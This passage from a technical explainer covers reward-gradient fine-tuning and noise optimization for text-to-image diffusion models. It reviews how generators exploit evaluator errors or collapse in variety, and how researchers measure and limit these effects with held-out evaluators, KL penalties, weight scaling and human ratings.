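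The main obstacle is memory, because the denoising network runs 50 times per image and the backward pass needs the intermediate values of every run. In DRaFT, Clark and colleagues store only the latent at the start of each step and recompute the step's other values when the backward pass reaches it. They also freeze the original weights and use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product $BA$ of two thin matrices to a weight matrix $W$ and trains only $A$ and $B$. With an inner dimension of 8, a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix needs 16,000 trainable numbers instead of a million.

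### Where to cut the gradient

The backward pass doesn't have to go all the way to the first step. To see what each step contributes, divide the deterministic sampling rule by $a_{t-1}$ and add up the steps:

$$x_0=\frac{x_T}{a_T}-\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t),\qquad w_t=\frac{b_t}{a_t}-\frac{b_{t-1}}{a_{t-1}} .$$

The finished image is the rescaled starting noise minus a weighted sum of the network's predictions. Changing $\theta$ changes each prediction directly, and it also changes the noisy images that later steps receive, which alters the predictions at those steps. Reward backpropagation methods differ in which steps they include in the gradient and in whether they include this indirect effect.

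The scores below are from Clark and colleagues, who trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 for 10,000 updates and tested it on separate prompts.

| Method | Steps that receive the gradient | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | none | 0.270 |
| DRaFT | all 50 | 0.303 |
| DRaFT-30 | last 30 | 0.312 |
| DRaFT-10 | last 10 | 0.343 |
| DRaFT-5 | last 5 | 0.350 |
| DRaFT-1 | last one | 0.347 |
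| DRaFT-LV | last one, repeated on noised copies | 0.354 |
| ReFL | one of the last 20, at random | 0.343 |
| AlignProp | last K, with K drawn at random | – |
| DRTune | selected steps, direct route only | – |

ReFL stops sampling at the chosen step and scores the estimate $\hat x_0$ instead of a finished image. ReFL would be identical to DRaFT-1 if it always chose the last step. DRaFT-LV adds a little fresh noise to the finished image, denoises it again, and sums the gradients over several such copies. With two copies, it learned about twice as fast as DRaFT-1 for roughly 10% more computation. DRTune blocks the gradient at the network's input, which removes the second route. Early steps can then receive a gradient that hasn't passed through the later runs of the network.

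Full DRaFT's poor result is surprising because it is the only DRaFT variant that follows the true gradient of $J$. The trouble comes from the second route, where each step multiplies the gradient by another matrix. If each of 50 steps stretched some direction by 20%, the whole path would stretch it about 9,000-fold. Clark and colleagues found that gradients grew explosively with K and, once K exceeded 30, were almost perpendicular to the DRaFT-1 gradient. Capping the gradient's length helped full DRaFT but didn't close the gap, probably because a cap leaves the direction unchanged.

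DRaFT-1 avoids this problem, but it ignores 49 of the 50 terms in the sum. It can still change the whole picture because every step uses the same weights. To check this, Clark and colleagues used the trained LoRA weights for only the last few steps of sampling and the original weights before that. The images changed substantially only when the new weights ran for at least 10 to 20 steps. Training on almost clean images had therefore also changed how the network handled much noisier ones, where sampling settles the composition. DRaFT-1 gave the most reward for a given amount of computation, although DRaFT-5 reached a slightly higher final reward.

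Clark and colleagues tried to save computation in DRaFT-LV by computing the evaluator's input gradient once, for the finished image, and reusing it for the noised copies. Training became unstable and the generator didn't learn effectively. They suspect that the gradient at a copy differs too much from the gradient at the original, even though the two images are nearly alike. This would happen if the evaluator's gradient consisted largely of small errors.

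### What the trained generators produced

For their first comparison, Clark and colleagues trained on the LAION aesthetic predictor with 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal. They report raising the score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, the reinforcement learning method. DDPO needed 50,000 scored images to reach 7.4, so a factor of 200 would mean about 250 images. (The DDPO figures are from its developers, who reran the experiment because their first aesthetic scorer had a bug.)

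The images improved at first, but with further training the generators collapsed to very similar high-scoring ones. $J$ doesn't reward variety, so even a perfect evaluator could cause some collapse. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* offers a proof that reward hacking is inevitable, and describes it as overfitting that reduces diversity. The aesthetic predictor makes the collapse worse because it doesn't take the prompt as input. The same image scores highest for "cat" and "camel", so a generator trained on the predictor's score gets no reward for making the images for the two prompts different.

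HPSv2 does take the prompt as input, and training on its score gave the images a recognizable style, more colourful and less photographic. A generator trained on the 45 animal prompts applied the same style to other subjects.

The HPSv2 scores also rose far above their usual range. Seven other generators compared, including DALL-E 2 and SDXL, averaged between 0.236 and 0.279. DRaFT-LV reached 0.354, and its margin over the original model was about nine times that of the best of those seven. HPSv2 was tested against human choices on images from ordinary generators and real photographs, so its good agreement there is only weak evidence that it matches human choices on images that score this high.

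Two further runs help separate what the generator learned about prompts from what it learned about the evaluator. When Clark and colleagues trained DRaFT-1 on HPSv2 with prompts from Pick-a-Pic instead of HPSv2's own collection, it kept 83% of the gain in HPSv2 score. When they trained it on PickScore and measured HPSv2, it kept only 23%. Most of the improvement is therefore specific to the evaluator used in training. Part of the difference may reflect real differences in preference, since the two evaluators were trained on different people's choices, but both are retrained versions of the same CLIP model, so we might expect their scores to agree more.

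Some of the gain was real improvement rather than exploitation. In a longer run, the reward was a weighted sum of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score. For the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", the original generator drew what the prompt asked for less than half the time, and the trained one almost always did. But the trained generator also added rich detail when a prompt asked for a simple drawing, because it applied a preference that is right on average to a prompt that called for something else.

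The clearest error appeared when the evaluator was a classifier. Clark and colleagues prompted the generator for a mouse, a dog or a bear, and rewarded it when a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified the image as a cat. The resulting animals mostly kept their own shapes but acquired cat-like textures. Clark and colleagues take this as evidence that the classifier relies on texture. Direct attacks on pixels cause the same misclassification with invisible changes. Training through the generator produced a visible change, perhaps because a few weights shared across many images can't encode a separate faint pattern for each.

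An optimizer can also go wrong when the score is an exact formula, with no learned errors. Another reward measured how much an image differs from its JPEG-compressed version. Training to make images hard to compress filled them with fine texture and gave one octopus more than eight arms. Too much of this training destroyed the images' meaning.

### Holding the training back

In an appendix on reward hacking, Clark and colleagues compare three remedies: stopping training early, adding a KL penalty computed only at the last denoising step, and multiplying the finished LoRA weights by a number below one, which gives a model between the original and the trained one. They trained on HPSv2 and looked for the remedy that kept the score from a held-out evaluator, PickScore, highest at a given HPSv2 score.

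Scaling the weights worked best. It also lets a user choose the strength after training, whereas each KL penalty requires its own training run. The combined-reward model uses a scaling factor of 0.75. The comparison tested a KL penalty only on the last step, and a penalty on all 50 steps might do better.

They had less success in preventing collapse. They tried dropout, which switches off random units in the evaluator during training, but the images collapsed even with 95% of the units switched off. One possible reason is that the aesthetic predictor is linear in the image's CLIP embedding. Dropout makes a linear scorer's gradient noisier, but on average it points the same way, so the same image still scores highest. They then rewarded the generator for making the images in a batch differ. This increased variety, but it lowered the aesthetic score and could make the pictures overly stylized.

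Results also depend on how far training goes. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) compares several training methods after each reaches an aesthetic score of about 6, so that none looks better merely because it optimized less. The paper's own method largely avoids exploiting the scorer up to a score of 7, and other measures decline slightly late in training. The paper calls some over-optimization inevitable.

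### Optimizing the noise for one image

The same gradient can instead optimize the starting noise $z$ for each image, leaving the weights unchanged. DOODL, a method from 2023, did this with an ordinary diffusion model and took about ten minutes per image. Clark and colleagues ran a version with 20 updates and found it about 60 times slower than normal sampling. DOODL resets the length of the noise vector after each update, because random noise in so many dimensions nearly always has almost the same length.

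Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, sped this up by using generators trained to produce an image in a single step. The backward pass then crosses the network once, so gradients can't explode along a chain of steps, and 50 updates take 20 to 50 seconds. They maximize a weighted sum of ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP similarity, so that an error has to fool more than one evaluator to pay off well. They also add a term that keeps the noise at a typical length:

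$$K(z)=(d-1)\log\|z\|-\tfrac12\|z\|^2 ,$$

where $d$ is the number of values in $z$. People in their studies preferred the results to those of SDXL, a popular multi-step generator, nearly twice as often as the reverse. Eyring and colleagues argue that if the one-step generator is well calibrated and the noise stays near its usual distribution, the images should not show reward hacking. They nevertheless stop after at most 50 updates and say that reaching the true optimum would be undesirable.

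*Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) studies direct noise optimization (DNO), which gives the search more freedom. The sampler adds fresh noise at each step, and DNO optimizes all of that noise as well as the starting noise. With 50 steps and Stable Diffusion's latent of 16,384 values, the search adjusts more than 800,000 numbers, slightly more than the finished image contains. Optimizing all the noise raised scores faster than optimizing the starting noise alone.

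It also made failures easy to produce. When Tang and colleagues asked for a black duck and rewarded average pixel brightness, the duck was white after 50 updates. They attribute such failures to noise drifting into regions that random draws almost never reach. The generator was not trained on such inputs, so its predictions can be badly wrong.

Tang and colleagues add a penalty for noise that doesn't look random. They split the noise vector into pairs of values, compare the pairs' mean and covariance with those of true Gaussian noise, and repeat this after shuffling the vector. In the brightness tests, penalized images stayed closer to their prompts than unpenalized ones of almost the same brightness. When the target was the aesthetic score, the penalty kept HPSv2 and PickScore from falling and hardly slowed the search. The penalty is designed only to keep the noise looking random, not to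 prevent shortcuts in the reward itself, which an optimizer can exploit with images the generator might ordinarily produce.

### Why ordinary-looking noise can give a bad image

The noise has the same distribution for every prompt, so a noise vector that is ordinary for "duck" is equally ordinary for "fly", and no test of the noise alone can show whether the picture contains a fly. If the reward doesn't depend on the prompt either, as with brightness and the aesthetic score, only the generator keeps the image on the subject. Generators sometimes produce images that don't match the prompt even with random noise, and a search over the noise may find those cases.

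A second problem is that noise can have a typical length and still be very unlikely as a random draw. In $d=16{,}384$ dimensions, the squared length of random Gaussian noise averages 16,384, with a standard deviation of 181. Its component along any one direction is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose a search increases the component to 10 along the direction that raises the score most. A random draw would reach that value about once in $10^{23}$ tries. But the squared length grows by only about 100, which is within its normal variation, and shrinking the other components slightly would offset even that. If only the length is restricted, the component can reach 128, the full length of the noise.

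Stricter tests rule out more but leave a similar gap. *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* (Hwang and Sung, 2026) takes the Fourier transform of the noise, divides the frequencies into blocks of 16, and fixes two measures of total magnitude in each block, which stops any frequency from dominating. Hwang and Sung drew a million random vectors and found that each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.988 with the nearest vector that meets these constraints. If the evaluator's gradient looks like random noise, some permitted vector will therefore point almost exactly along it. The constraints remove visible patterns from the noise, but an optimizer can still choose the noise for its effect on the score.

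Measuring randomness is difficult. The most probable vector under a Gaussian is all zeros, but random draws look nothing like it, so a penalty on improbable noise pulls toward an input that the generator never receives. In *What Is It Like to Be a Noise?*, Chang, Lascheit and colleagues (2026) started from noise with a checkerboard pattern and found that correcting only the distribution of its values did not produce good noise. They also had to compare neighbouring values, and to repeat the comparison on shrunken copies of the noise to catch longer-range patterns.

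Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, argue directly that restrictions on the noise are insufficient. Their proof uses a toy sampler in which each step multiplies the image by a number $\theta>1$ and adds noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Two starting points $z_1$ and $z_2$ then give image distributions whose KL divergence is

$$\frac{\theta^{2T}(\theta^2-1)}{2\sigma^2(\theta^{2T}-1)}\,(z_1-z_2)^2 .$$

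If $\theta$ is large, even nearby starting points give very different images, which rules out a guarantee based on distance from the original noise. DNO's penalty doesn't measure that distance, so evidence against the penalty has to come from experiments.

Zhai and colleagues ran DNO with its penalty on Stable Diffusion 1.5. When they optimized the aesthetic score for the prompt "generate an image of a fly", the resulting image scored highly but did not show a fly. Their method, MIRA, penalizes an estimate of how far the distribution of images has moved from the one the original noise would have produced. The table below gives averages over 45 animal prompts. The last column shows the share of prompts for which GPT-4o, a vision-language model, preferred the result to the original generator's image.

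| Method | Minutes per image | Aesthetic score | CLIP similarity to prompt | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.04 | 5.37 | – | – |
| Best of 50 | 1.64 | 6.11 | 24.1 | 56% |
| DNO with penalty | 5 | 9.04 | 23.0 | 42% |
| MIRA | 5 | 5.65 | 26.0 | 60% |

In a separate study with 100 people, MIRA's images won 80% of comparisons with DNO's. This is good evidence that DNO gained its extra 3.7 points of aesthetic score without producing better images, despite its noise penalty.

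The case for MIRA itself is weaker. It raised the score by less than 0.3, so it may win largely because it changes the image less, and stopping DNO early could have had a similar effect. With 45 prompts, chance would also often produce a result like 60%. At equal running time, MIRA beat best-of-50 on 53% of prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-4o was instructed to avoid vivid colours and heavy sharpening, typical signs of over-optimization, so the test somewhat favoured a cautious method. On SDXL, a stronger generator, people preferred MIRA to DNO only 56% of the time.

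*Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) also concludes that DNO's penalty is not enough. When DNO maximized PickScore for 30 updates, unnatural noise patterns appeared in finely textured parts of the image. The paper argues that the gradient is steepest along high-frequency directions, so the search changes texture long before it changes content. Feature visualization behaves the same way when it optimizes pixels directly, but here the behaviour appears even though the optimizer changes the image only through a generator.

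Hwang and Sung are more optimistic. They apply their Fourier constraints to both the noise and the gradient at every update, instead of adding a penalty. On FLUX-schnell, a one-step generator, 200 updates raised the aesthetic score from 5.99 to 8.91. PickScore, which they did not optimize, stayed at 0.22, and the images did not become less varied. Earlier penalties reached an aesthetic score of about 7.1 without lowering PickScore.

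The two sets of results may be compatible, because the searches differed in size and in number of sampling steps. Zhai and colleagues used 100 steps with noise at each, which gives DNO about 1.6 million noise values to adjust. The FLUX-schnell search has 65,536, and its single step gives errors fewer chances to build up. Nobody has run both methods on the same generator with human raters, so this explanation is a guess.

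An unchanged PickScore is also ambiguous. It suggests that the optimization did no great damage. But PickScore predicts people's preferences, so it should have risen if people really liked the images three points more on a ten-point scale.

### A habit in the weights or a search for each image

Fine-tuning uses most of its compute once, up front, while optimizing the starting noise uses compute for every image. A small DRaFT run took about 1.5 hours on four of Google's TPU chips, and a large one took 8 hours on 16. DNO took five minutes per image on one GPU. If the chips are treated as equal, which is only roughly right, the small run used as much compute as 72 DNO images and the large one as much as about 1,500. ReNO needs much less compute per image, so the large run equals some 9,000 to 23,000 ReNO images. Noise optimization therefore suits someone who wants a few images or often changes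 evaluators, and fine-tuning suits a service that uses one evaluator for everybody.

Fine-tuning a generator and searching for a single image are also likely to find different kinds of error in the evaluator. Training averages the gradient over many prompts and draws of noise, so an error that raises the score of only one image mostly cancels out, while one that works on nearly every image accumulates. This would explain why DRaFT's failures recur across images, such as strong colours, added detail or a single repeated picture. A search for one image does no such averaging, so it can use an error that works only for that prompt and that noise, and the next search may find a different one.

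When fine-tuning teaches a generator to exploit the evaluator's errors, the habit is easier to notice than exploitation in per-image search, because a few dozen images will usually show it. Scaling down the LoRA weights can also weaken it. But correcting the evaluator doesn't remove the habit until the generator is retrained or restored, whereas in search the correction helps from the next image onward. Search does require checking each image, since a clean result for one prompt is little evidence about the next. Hong and colleagues also found lasting exploitation in generators trained by reinforcement learning, so a generator can learn these habits without the evaluator's gradient.

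Researchers were still working on both approaches in 2026. Noise optimization had largely become practical through one-step generators. Hwang and Sung tested it on FLUX-schnell, SDXL-Turbo, SANA-Sprint and SD-Turbo. On FLUX-schnell, about 70 seconds of search matched results that took nearly four minutes with earlier penalties. ReNO and DNO were standard baselines. A small network can also be trained to supply the improved noise directly, which removes the wait but replaces the search for each image with a learned mapping.

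The same generator can undergo both fine-tuning and noise optimization. Eyring and colleagues optimized the noise of several generators, including HyperSDXL, which had already undergone reward fine-tuning before its release. A search over its noise starts with any errors that training left in the weights and can add new ones for each image.

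## Telling exploitation from improvement and from loss of variety

A generator that scores higher after training may really have improved, usually with side effects. Clark and colleagues' generator, for instance, followed some prompts better but added unrequested detail. A higher-scoring generator may instead have exploited the evaluator's errors, raising its score without raising the intended quality. Or it may have collapsed and now produce almost the same image every time. Improvement and exploitation can't both describe the same stretch of training, because quality rises only with improvement. Collapse is a property of a set of images and can accompany either.

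Researchers use "reward hacking" for both exploitation and loss of variety (collapse). *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) reserves the term for cases where scores rise but people judge the images to be worse. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) use it for collapse, which they say would happen with any evaluator. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, also count collapse as reward hacking but blame the evaluator's biases. A better evaluator would prevent collapse if Chen, Hu and colleagues are right, but not if Jena and colleagues are.

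### Oversaturated pictures and other hard cases

Training on preference scores often makes colours very saturated, which some people like. Suppose 60% of people prefer the more saturated of two versions of a picture. Under the formula that preference models use, that version should score ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher, so an evaluator that gives this result is correct. A generator trained on that evaluator's scores will make the saturated version for everyone, including the 40% who prefer the other. If intended quality means what most people prefer, this is an improvement, with loss of variety as a side effect.

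Now suppose training continues, the colours get stronger still, and only 45% of people prefer the latest version to the previous one. If the score is still rising, that rise is exploitation. One training run can therefore contain both improvement and exploitation, and finding where one turns into the other means showing people images from several points in the run. How people judge also matters, because someone who compares two pictures for a few seconds may pick the more vivid one but be tired of the look by the twentieth picture.

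Sometimes the prompt is enough to tell exploitation from improvement. Chen and colleagues show an oily, over-rendered image generated from a prompt that asked for minimalism. A person rated it low, but HPS-v2.1, an updated HPSv2, scored it highly. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, found that a trained generator drifted toward photorealism when the prompt asked for a storybook illustration. Because it can be hard to tell from one image whether the photorealism is excessive, they compare it with the untrained generator's image for the same prompt.

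An evaluator's effect also depends on the generator, so knowing the evaluator's biases is not enough to predict it. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), a study of models that fill in missing parts of pictures, reports that PickScore suited a model whose images were already vibrant, while HPSv2 suited one whose images were plain. Its successor, *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), again finds that both evaluators have biases in brightness, composition and colour, and that the effects of these biases vary between generators.

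Exploitation is harder to tell from improvement when training trades one kind of quality for another. Ban and colleagues trained the generator FLUX.2 on a preference score alone and used the language model Gemini to compare its images with the untrained model's. Faithfulness to the prompt fell below the untrained model's level and kept falling, while aesthetics held up. They explain that a single overall score lets gains in appearance offset missing objects. This would still be an improvement if people preferred the images overall. But the trained model's overall win rate never exceeded 50.7% (95% interval 48.0% to 53.3%) even as the preference score kept rising, so if Gemini's judgments are right, the training was exploiting the score.

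### Why even a perfect evaluator leads to collapse

Take one prompt, and let $r(x)$ be a reward that matches people's judgement exactly. Training without any restriction looks for the distribution of images $p$ that maximizes the average reward:

$$\max_p \int p(x)\,r(x)\,dx,\qquad p(x)\ge 0,\quad \int p(x)\,dx=1 .$$

Jena and colleagues handle the second condition with a multiplier $\lambda$, which turns the quantity to maximize into

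$$\int p(x)\,\big(r(x)-\lambda\big)\,dx+\lambda .$$

Wherever $r(x)$ is below $\lambda$, any probability lowers the total, so $p(x)$ must be zero. If $r(x)$ were above $\lambda$ anywhere, adding probability there would raise the total without limit and break the condition. So $\lambda$ must equal the highest reward, and all the probability lies where the reward reaches it. If only one image $x^*$ reaches it, the best generator for that prompt produces $x^*$ every time.

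An average can equal the maximum only if every item in it does, which leads to the same conclusion. This holds however small the differences are. If two images score 0.300 and 0.301, the optimum never includes the first, even though hardly anyone would care which one they got. It also holds for any training method, because the proof concerns only the objective. The same reasoning explains why switching off random parts of the evaluator did not prevent DRaFT's collapse. Averaged over the random choices, the evaluator is still a fixed reward function.

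Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, had made this argument for language models. They treat collapse and a misspecified reward as separate problems, and say that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, one would not want a model that writes only the best text. In a footnote they grant that one best output might be enough for a translation or a summary. Likewise, collapse in an image generator is a loss for someone who wants twenty ideas for a logo, but may not be for someone who wants only one. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces the pressure toward collapse to the objective itself.

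Collapse alone is therefore not evidence that an evaluator is faulty. Varied output is not evidence that the evaluator is sound either, because a generator can produce many different pictures that all have deformed hands.

### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes $p$ can be any distribution. A real generator can't produce every distribution, especially if training changes only a small set of added weights, but Jena and colleagues still saw severe collapse in that case. The proof also covers only the end point, not how soon a generator gets there, and a short run may improve the images while losing little variety.

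This assumes that only the reward matters. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best distribution is instead the original generator's distribution reweighted by $e^{r(x)/\beta}$, as in the two-variable example of guidance. Every image the original generator could make keeps some probability, but how much depends on $\beta$. Suppose the images that scored 0.300 and 0.301 were equally likely under the original generator. At $\beta=0.01$ the better one gets 52.5% of their combined probability, and at $\beta=0.0001$ it gets 99.995%, which is nearly complete collapse.

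The proof also makes two assumptions about the reward. The evaluator must score each image separately, so the proof doesn't cover a reward for making the images in a batch differ. The maximum must also not be flat, as it is when a detector gives the same top score to any picture with two cats, because the generator can then produce many different pictures that all earn that score.

Finally, the proof picks a best image *for each prompt*. It predicts that repeated requests for "a cat" will give the same cat, but not that different prompts will give the same picture, unless the evaluator ignores the prompt as the aesthetic predictor does. This makes it possible to separate two kinds of sameness. Chen and colleagues tested generators on 3,200 prompts that explicitly ask for different people, art styles, arrangements of objects, or tones such as black and white. They compared the generator FLUX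 before and after training on HPS-v2.1 with Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method:

- The variety of layouts among images for the *same* prompt fell from 0.563 to 0.389.
- Across *different* prompts, the average similarity between faces rose from 0.280 to 0.391.
- Coverage of art styles fell from 0.179 to 0.044, and the spread of tones from 0.408 to 0.168.

The proof predicts the loss of layouts. The other changes need a further cause, because an accurate evaluator that takes the prompt into account would give a colourful picture a lower score when the prompt asked for black and white. The evaluator's biases are a plausible cause, so Chen and colleagues and Jena and colleagues may each be right about part of the problem. But a style learned on the training prompts could also spread to other prompts without any error in the scores, because all prompts share the generator's weights.

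### Measuring variety

FID and recall can compare a trained generator with the original, but Jena and colleagues point out that both penalize any change in the images, including an intended change of style. They propose a spectral distance that compares only the spread of the two sets of images. It takes the variances of each set along its main directions, pairs them in order of size, and adds up the squared differences.

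A two-dimensional example shows how far the measures can disagree. Suppose the original images have variances of 4 and 1. Generator A keeps these variances but moves the average by 3. Generator B keeps the average but reduces the variances to 1 and 0.25.

| Generator | FID | Spectral distance |
|---|---|---|
| A: new style, same variety | 9 | 0 |
| B: same style, less variety | 1.25 | 9.56 |

The collapsed generator gets the better FID. Spectral distance ranks this case correctly, but it doesn't depend on what varies, so a generator that replaced variety in pose with an equal variety of background noise could get a perfect score. Both measures also use an ImageNet classifier's internal vectors, so they may miss differences to which that classifier is insensitive.

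Chen and colleagues' measure of tone uses no neural network, so it can't share a learned error with the evaluator. It is a crude measure that adds up how much average saturation, brightness and contrast vary from image to image.

### Asking people

Human ratings are the closest measure of intended quality, but a small study can miss a real difference. With $n$ independent votes between two generators, the standard error of the win rate is about $50/\sqrt n$ percentage points. Distinguishing a true win rate of 55% from 50% takes about 400 votes, and distinguishing 52% from 50% takes about 2,500. Votes from the same few people, or on the same few prompts, provide less information than the same number of independent votes.

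The question also has to fit the problem, because people who see only one image from each generator can't notice collapse, however many votes they cast. Jena and colleagues showed 36 participants sets of nine images and asked separate questions about diversity, quality and match to the prompt, collecting more than 1,500 votes. Some people voted far more often than others, but weighting each person equally gave similar results. Chen and colleagues had 20 people choose which of five generators best reflected the variety that the prompts requested. For tone, the untrained FLUX got 26.7% of the choices and its Flow-GRPO version got 7.7%.

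A general vote for the better picture can also fail to reveal particular faults. Ban and colleagues argue that such votes contain little information about whether every requested object is present. A preference model trained on these votes learns the same weakness, and a later vote of the same kind may not expose it. Asking people directly whether objects are missing or limbs are deformed would expose it.

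### Asking another evaluator

Held-out evaluators need little enough compute to run throughout training. If the score used for training rises while the held-out score falls, exploitation is a likely explanation. A rise in both is harder to interpret, because the two evaluators may make the same mistakes, especially if both are built on CLIP, as HPSv2, PickScore and the aesthetic predictor are.

Suppose each evaluator's score equals intended quality plus an error, the errors have the same spread, and their correlation is $\rho$. If a share $f$ of the gain on the training evaluator is real, the held-out score should rise on average by

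$$f+\rho\,(1-f)$$

for each point of that gain. With $\rho=0.5$, the held-out score rises by half a point even when $f=0$ and no image has improved. A fall is more informative in this model. If $\rho$ is zero or positive, the held-out score can fall only if quality fell too. Real evaluators also differ in what they are supposed to measure, so a fall may just mean that training traded one kind of quality for another.

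Chen and colleagues trained FLUX on HPS-v2.1 using two reinforcement learning methods and measured it with several evaluators before and after training. The evaluators included Q-Align, a vision-language model that rates image quality, and GenEval, which uses object detectors to check for the requested objects.

| Evaluator | Before training | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS-v2.1 (used in training) | 0.310 | 0.361 | 0.367 |
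| PickScore | 0.240 | 0.241 | 0.239 |
| ImageReward | 1.670 | 1.664 | 1.703 |
| Q-Align | 4.922 | 4.930 | 4.969 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.417 | 6.068 | 5.888 |
| CLIP similarity to prompt | 0.315 | 0.293 | 0.283 |
| GenEval | 0.663 | 0.522 | 0.517 |

The Flow-GRPO model's ImageReward and Q-Align scores alone suggested that it had improved, but GenEval shows that it had become much worse at drawing what people asked for. Scorers that share a backbone don't necessarily make the same errors. HPS-v2.1 is a retrained CLIP, yet CLIP similarity still fell.

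Large language models that accept images are newer judges and don't share the training history of CLIP-based scorers, but their judgments differ. Ban and colleagues trained one version of FLUX.2 on their own preference model and another on PickScore. With Gemini as the judge, the first won 50.7% of comparisons with the untrained model and the second won 46.1%. With GPT-5.4, the order reversed, to 41.7% and 51.7%. One version of another generator, Ideogram 4, won 40.1% of comparisons with Gemini as the judge and 57.9% with GPT-5.4. Ban and colleagues also used Gemini to choose the best of five checkpoints from each run, which biases the Gemini figures upward a little.

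They then had people judge their final FLUX.2 model on Arena, a website where visitors choose between two images without knowing which models made them. Its rating was 69 points higher than the untrained model's, equivalent to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. The win rates from the automated judges had ranged from 57% to 66%, depending on the judge and the preference model used in training. These estimates were about right for this large improvement, although the automated judges' results had conflicted on smaller differences.

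### Structural defects under every reward

Hong and colleagues tracked each of their training runs with eight evaluators throughout. They trained Janus-Pro, a generator that builds an image piece by piece instead of by denoising, by reinforcement learning for about 3,000 steps with each of four rewards: HPSv2, an object detector called Grounding DINO, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt (ORM), and HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together.

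Each reward mainly raised the scores of evaluators that resemble it. Training on HPSv2 raised the HPSv2 and aesthetic scores but lowered the scores for correct objects and prompt match. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM did the opposite. Scores from PickScore and two vision-language scorers did not rise steadily under any of the four rewards. The combined reward gave more stable, moderate gains. In the HPSv2 run, the scores began to collapse shortly after step 1,200.

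As expected, the HPSv2 reward led to vivid, oversaturated scenes, while Grounding DINO and ORM led to plain ones centred on the requested objects. But all four rewards led to structural defects such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body with a bear's head.

To find out why no reward prevented this, Hong and colleagues ran the test on 202 pairs of clean and defective images, in which HPSv2 did about as well as guessing and the aesthetic predictor somewhat worse. The separate counts reveal two kinds of failure:

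| Evaluator | Clean image higher | Tie | Defective image higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

Grounding DINO and ORM usually gave the clean and defective images the same score, so a defect would rarely change the reward of a generator trained on them. When the scores differed, the clean image scored higher about three times out of four. HPSv2 never gave the two images the same score, and it scored the defective one higher almost half the time.

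ArtifactReward, in the last row, is Hong and colleagues' own remedy and has an accuracy of 80%. They ask a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts, and the score is the probability of "no" relative to "yes". An automatic procedure repeatedly reworded the question, using about 200 labelled images to find a wording that separated clean images from defective ones. They did not retrain the model itself. They don't say whether the 202 test pairs excluded those labelled images, so 80% may be too high.

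They then added ArtifactReward to each of the four rewards and to T2I-R1, an existing recipe that mixes several rewards. The table gives overall scores on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o rates consistency with the prompt (70% of the score), realism (20%) and aesthetics (10%). Janus-Pro has versions with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. "+ AR" means with ArtifactReward.

| Training reward | 1B | 1B + AR | 7B | 7B + AR |
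|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.278 | – | 0.469 | – |
| HPSv2 | 0.359 | 0.380 | 0.451 | 0.488 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.329 | 0.382 | 0.469 | 0.494 |
| ORM | 0.370 | 0.396 | 0.485 | 0.512 |
| HPSv2 + Grounding DINO | 0.379 | 0.401 | 0.516 | 0.523 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.392 | 0.404 | 0.516 | 0.535 |

ArtifactReward raised the overall score in all ten cases, mostly by raising the realism score. For the larger model trained on HPSv2, realism rose from 0.475 to 0.661. On a second benchmark, LMM4LMM, the total score rose by smaller amounts in nine of the ten cases. On a third, EvalAlign, the faithfulness score of the smaller model trained on HPSv2 rose from 0.757 to 0.930.

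The HPSv2 row also shows that the same reward can improve one generator and make another worse overall. Without ArtifactReward, HPSv2 training raised the smaller model's consistency, realism and aesthetics on WISE. It also raised aesthetics in the larger model, which started from a much higher level, but lowered consistency, realism and the overall score. A weak generator can probably improve a lot before the evaluator's errors matter, because it has more real improvement left to make than a strong one.

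These benchmark scores all come from automated judges, GPT-4o for WISE and fine-tuned multimodal language models for the other two. Such judges could share errors with ArtifactReward, which is also a vision-language model. Adding ArtifactReward to HPSv2 lowered GPT-4o's aesthetic rating, from 0.612 to 0.547 for the smaller model. Hong and colleagues attribute such losses to less exaggerated colour. If they are right, GPT-4o also rates some oversaturated images higher. They report no human comparison of images from generators trained with and without ArtifactReward.

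## Does access to the gradient make exploitation worse?

Fine-tuning through an evaluator's gradient can exploit the evaluator, and so can reinforcement learning that uses only its scores. The claim that the gradient makes this worse could mean three things. The mildest version is that a gradient method finds the same exploits sooner. A stronger version is that it finds exploits that sampling would hardly ever find. The strongest is that its images are worse than another method's even when both have raised the score by the same amount. Stopping the gradient method earlier solves the problem if only speed differs, but if the strongest version is true, stopping at the same score still leaves worse images.

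### The experiment behind the claim

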